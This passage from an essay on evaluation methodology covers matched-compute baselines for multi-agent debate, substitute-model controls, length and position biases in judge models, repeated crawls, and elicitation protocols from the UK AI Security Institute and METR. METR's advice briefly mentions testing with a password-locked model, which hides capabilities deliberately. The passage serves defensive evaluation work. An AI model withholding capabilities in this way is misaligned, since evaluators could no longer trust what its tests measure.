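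An equal token budget doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model had to choose among four candidates, with the evidence divided among five agents. The evidence all the agents saw favoured a wrong candidate, while the pieces they saw separately favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time. A vote over 30 independent answers, which used almost the same number of tokens, found it 1.0% of the time.

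That is a gain of 17 points, but picking a candidate at random would succeed 25% of the time. In a placebo version, the agents received messages from unrelated questions and still did better than in the real debate, at 24.8%, although this version used about 50% more tokens. When the model got all the evidence in one prompt, it was right 92.5% of the time. So the debate beat a baseline that used as much compute, but it failed to combine the agents' evidence, which was its purpose.

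Researchers still dispute how often multi-agent systems help. Six of the nine audited studies were themselves sceptical audits, so this sample can't show how common false gains are in general. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave both kinds of system the same number of thinking tokens and concluded that extra computation explains many of the reported multi-agent advantages. "Outperform" is a strong word for the average result, though. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's count, the multi-agent systems were 0.7 points behind, or 0.2 points ahead after excluding a setup that is really one agent refining its own answer.

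*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also compares systems at matched compute budgets and finds some multi-agent pipelines more efficient than single agents. The largest gains from extra computation, about nine points, came on harder tasks and required 15 to 20 times the budget of a single chain of reasoning.

### The same seed in another model

A pipeline's output may come from its seed or its helper models rather than the model under test. One way to check is to replace the model under test and leave everything else unchanged. Zhong and colleagues did an extreme version of this with a random-weights network. For pipelines that need a model to follow instructions, a weaker or older model is a more practical substitute.

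Subtracting everything the weaker substitute model also finds removes some real knowledge. If the substitute also states that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the seed may have revealed it, or the fact may be so well known that both models learned it in training. What remains may still include guesses, because a strong model can infer more from a hint than a weak one. The ideal substitute would reason as well as the tested model but lack the facts, such as a model of similar ability whose training data ended before the events in question.

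Helper models that describe another model's activations in words need the same check. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that it is possible to do well on a common test of such descriptions without any access to the other model's internals. The descriptions often reflected what the helper itself knew. For example, if the activations show only that a text is about Australia, a helper that knows the capital could add "Canberra" from its own knowledge.

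### Judges that prefer long or tidy answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four judge models compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge chose a winner. When all the summaries had to fit the same length limit, the figure was 57%. Some of the preference for longer summaries may have been fair, since they can include more, but the uncontrolled comparison can't show how much.

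Swapping the order of the two summaries also reversed the verdict on up to 53% of pairs when the judges had to choose a winner. Allowing ties and having the judges reflect on their verdicts reduced disagreements between the verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%.

Formatting also affects which text judge models choose. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judge models chose text with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, 73% to 97% of the time. People chose it 57% of the time, but this figure comes from only two people and 30 pairs.

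*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, and treating a reversed verdict as a tie or sending it to a person. It also suggests giving the judge a reference answer, and either telling it to penalise needless length or cutting the longer answer to at most 20% longer than the shorter one. Cutting is a poor fit for extraction because it would remove some of the extra information the pipeline is supposed to find. For factual output, it is better to split both methods' answers into single statements, put them in the same plain format, mix them, and grade each without showing which method produced it.

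An experimenter can also test whether a judge is too generous by giving it mismatched pairs. In Choi and Song's study, a judge rated how faithfully the seeds described their source papers, and the average score was 4.82 out of 5. When Choi and Song paired each seed with an unrelated paper, every score fell to 1. The judge could evidently recognise a complete mismatch, but this doesn't establish that the novelty scores, on which the study's main conclusions depend, are equally sound.

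### Sources instead of a judge's memory

Blind grading doesn't help if a judge model relies on its memory and shares the tested model's errors.

Varying a pipeline's settings can't solve this either. Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of cut-offs for merging duplicates, and their three Llama models stayed in the same order, with recall changing by at most 0.017. But the cut-offs were close together, so a reworded duplicate that gets past one will often get past the others, and none of them affects whether a statement is true. A more informative test would add known falsehoods and deliberate rewordings to the output and count how many survive the filters.

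Experimenters should count a factual statement towards a gain only if outside sources support it, and they should also report the share of statements that those sources neither support nor contradict.

The control for ideas is to check whether someone has already published them. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models, whereas earlier studies had asked experts to rate novelty and feasibility. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it, and the researchers whose work was reused confirmed these cases. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at catching ideas that a model had deliberately copied.

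A copied idea can still be evidence of parametric knowledge, but not of a new connection.

### Running the whole pipeline again

One different answer near the start of a pipeline can change all the questions that follow, so the whole pipeline has to be rerun, rather than just single questions.

In Giordano and Razniewski's crawls about ancient Babylon, the first run found 1,060 entities whose names didn't appear in the second. Only 152 of them had a close match in the second run under another name. If the two runs had come from different methods, someone might have credited the first method with about 900 discoveries.

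Giordano and Razniewski looked at 20 of the entities that only the first run had found. The second run had most often missed them because it never reached the entity that led to them. The ten runs produced between 14 and 40 statements about King Hammurabi, and all 14 in the shortest answer also appeared in the longest.

Measures of overlap also need a baseline. On one measure, which compares each name with the name closest in meaning from the other run, repeated Babylon crawls scored 0.89 out of 1. Crawls about unrelated topics scored 0.44, which is the baseline for judging the 0.89.

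Keeping only what recurs across runs gives a more stable result. When Giordano and Razniewski kept the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group, 564 to 689 remained, and 75% had a close match in another group, compared with 58% between single runs. This takes three times as many runs and discards facts that the model produces only occasionally, which may be the ones that an elicitation method is meant to find.

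### What published protocols require

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities have written guidelines for elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* outlines a checklist for the institute's own researchers, who have to set a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. They also report negative results.

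*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the last set during tuning. The guide also recommends repeating trials, recording the settings that testers tried and discarded, and comparing any judge model with human graders.

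The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they can leave very few questions for the final score. A benchmark of 100 questions would leave about 25. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error on 25 questions is ten percentage points, which is too large to detect most of the gains that elicitation studies report.

METR (2024), a research nonprofit, likewise separates development tasks from test tasks, and lists two warning signs. A much higher score on the development tasks may mean the method is overfitted to them. Scores that vary widely across repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean a lucky guess is enough to do well. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model first, and suggests a password-locked model as a further test. It calls its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", since it had not yet run a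 full evaluation this way.

METR mainly worries about underestimating a dangerous model, so its guidelines let testers repair a run that failed for a trivial reason, such as a refusal or a bug, or count it as a success. Anyone measuring what a method adds would have to treat failed runs of the simpler comparison method the same way, or the repairs would look like part of the gain. Neither METR nor the international guide requires a comparison with a simpler method given an equal budget, because both focus on what a model can do rather than on how much a particular method contributes.

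### A worked evaluation

In an invented example, a pipeline receives a one-page summary of Canberra's history as its seed and returns 1,000 statements. Merging duplicates leaves 600. Outside sources support 480 of these, of which 390 were not in the summary. The experimenters then hold a plain conversation with the same model, using the same summary and the same number of tokens. The conversation yields 300 distinct, supported statements that were not in the summary.

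Comparing the pipeline's raw output with those 300 would suggest a gain of 700. The net advantage is $390-300=90$.

The pipeline found 200 statements that were absent from the plain conversation, and the conversation found 110 that the pipeline missed. Most of the pipeline's apparent novelty is ordinary variation between runs, not knowledge that plain asking can't reach. A second plain conversation also yielded 300 statements, and 150 of them (50%) were absent from the first, compared with 51% of the pipeline's statements.

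Even the advantage of 90 could be luck. In the Babylon crawls, the standard deviation of the number of entities was 12% of the average. If the same held here, the standard deviation would be about 47 statements for the pipeline, 36 for the conversation and 59 for the difference between them. A difference of 90 from one run of each method would be 1.5 standard deviations. If five runs of each method gave the same average difference, that average would be about 3.4 standard deviations from zero, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

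To support the stronger claim that plain asking can't reach the 200 statements, the experimenters should try plain asking many more times. They could hold 20 more plain conversations, each from a fresh start, and remove from the 200 every statement that turns up. The remaining statements are better candidates for knowledge that only the pipeline elicits.

### What outsiders can check

Many of these checks are easy for anyone who can send prompts to a model. It takes little effort to compare results with a constant guess, remove the subject from a question, swap the order of two answers or hold a second plain conversation. Checking statements against sources takes more work, but a random sample of a few hundred is often enough.

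Repeating a crawl as large as GPTKB costs thousands of dollars, but small crawls can also show how much runs vary. Giordano and Razniewski spent about $80 on OpenAI's models for their study, including trial runs.

Other controls require more than prompting a model. Randomising a network's weights, or training a probe on a control task, requires access to the network itself. Outsiders have this access to open models such as Llama but not to GPT-5 or Claude. Planting a secret in a model requires permission to train it. Checking whether a model ever saw a fact requires its training text, which few developers publish.

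Commercial services can make even text-only controls unreliable. Tran and Kiela found that problems with how these services limit thinking tokens, particularly for Google's Gemini 2.5, can make multi-agent systems look better than they are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same model with different capabilities. Hu and colleagues note that a company can withdraw a closed model, after which nobody can repeat the crawl.
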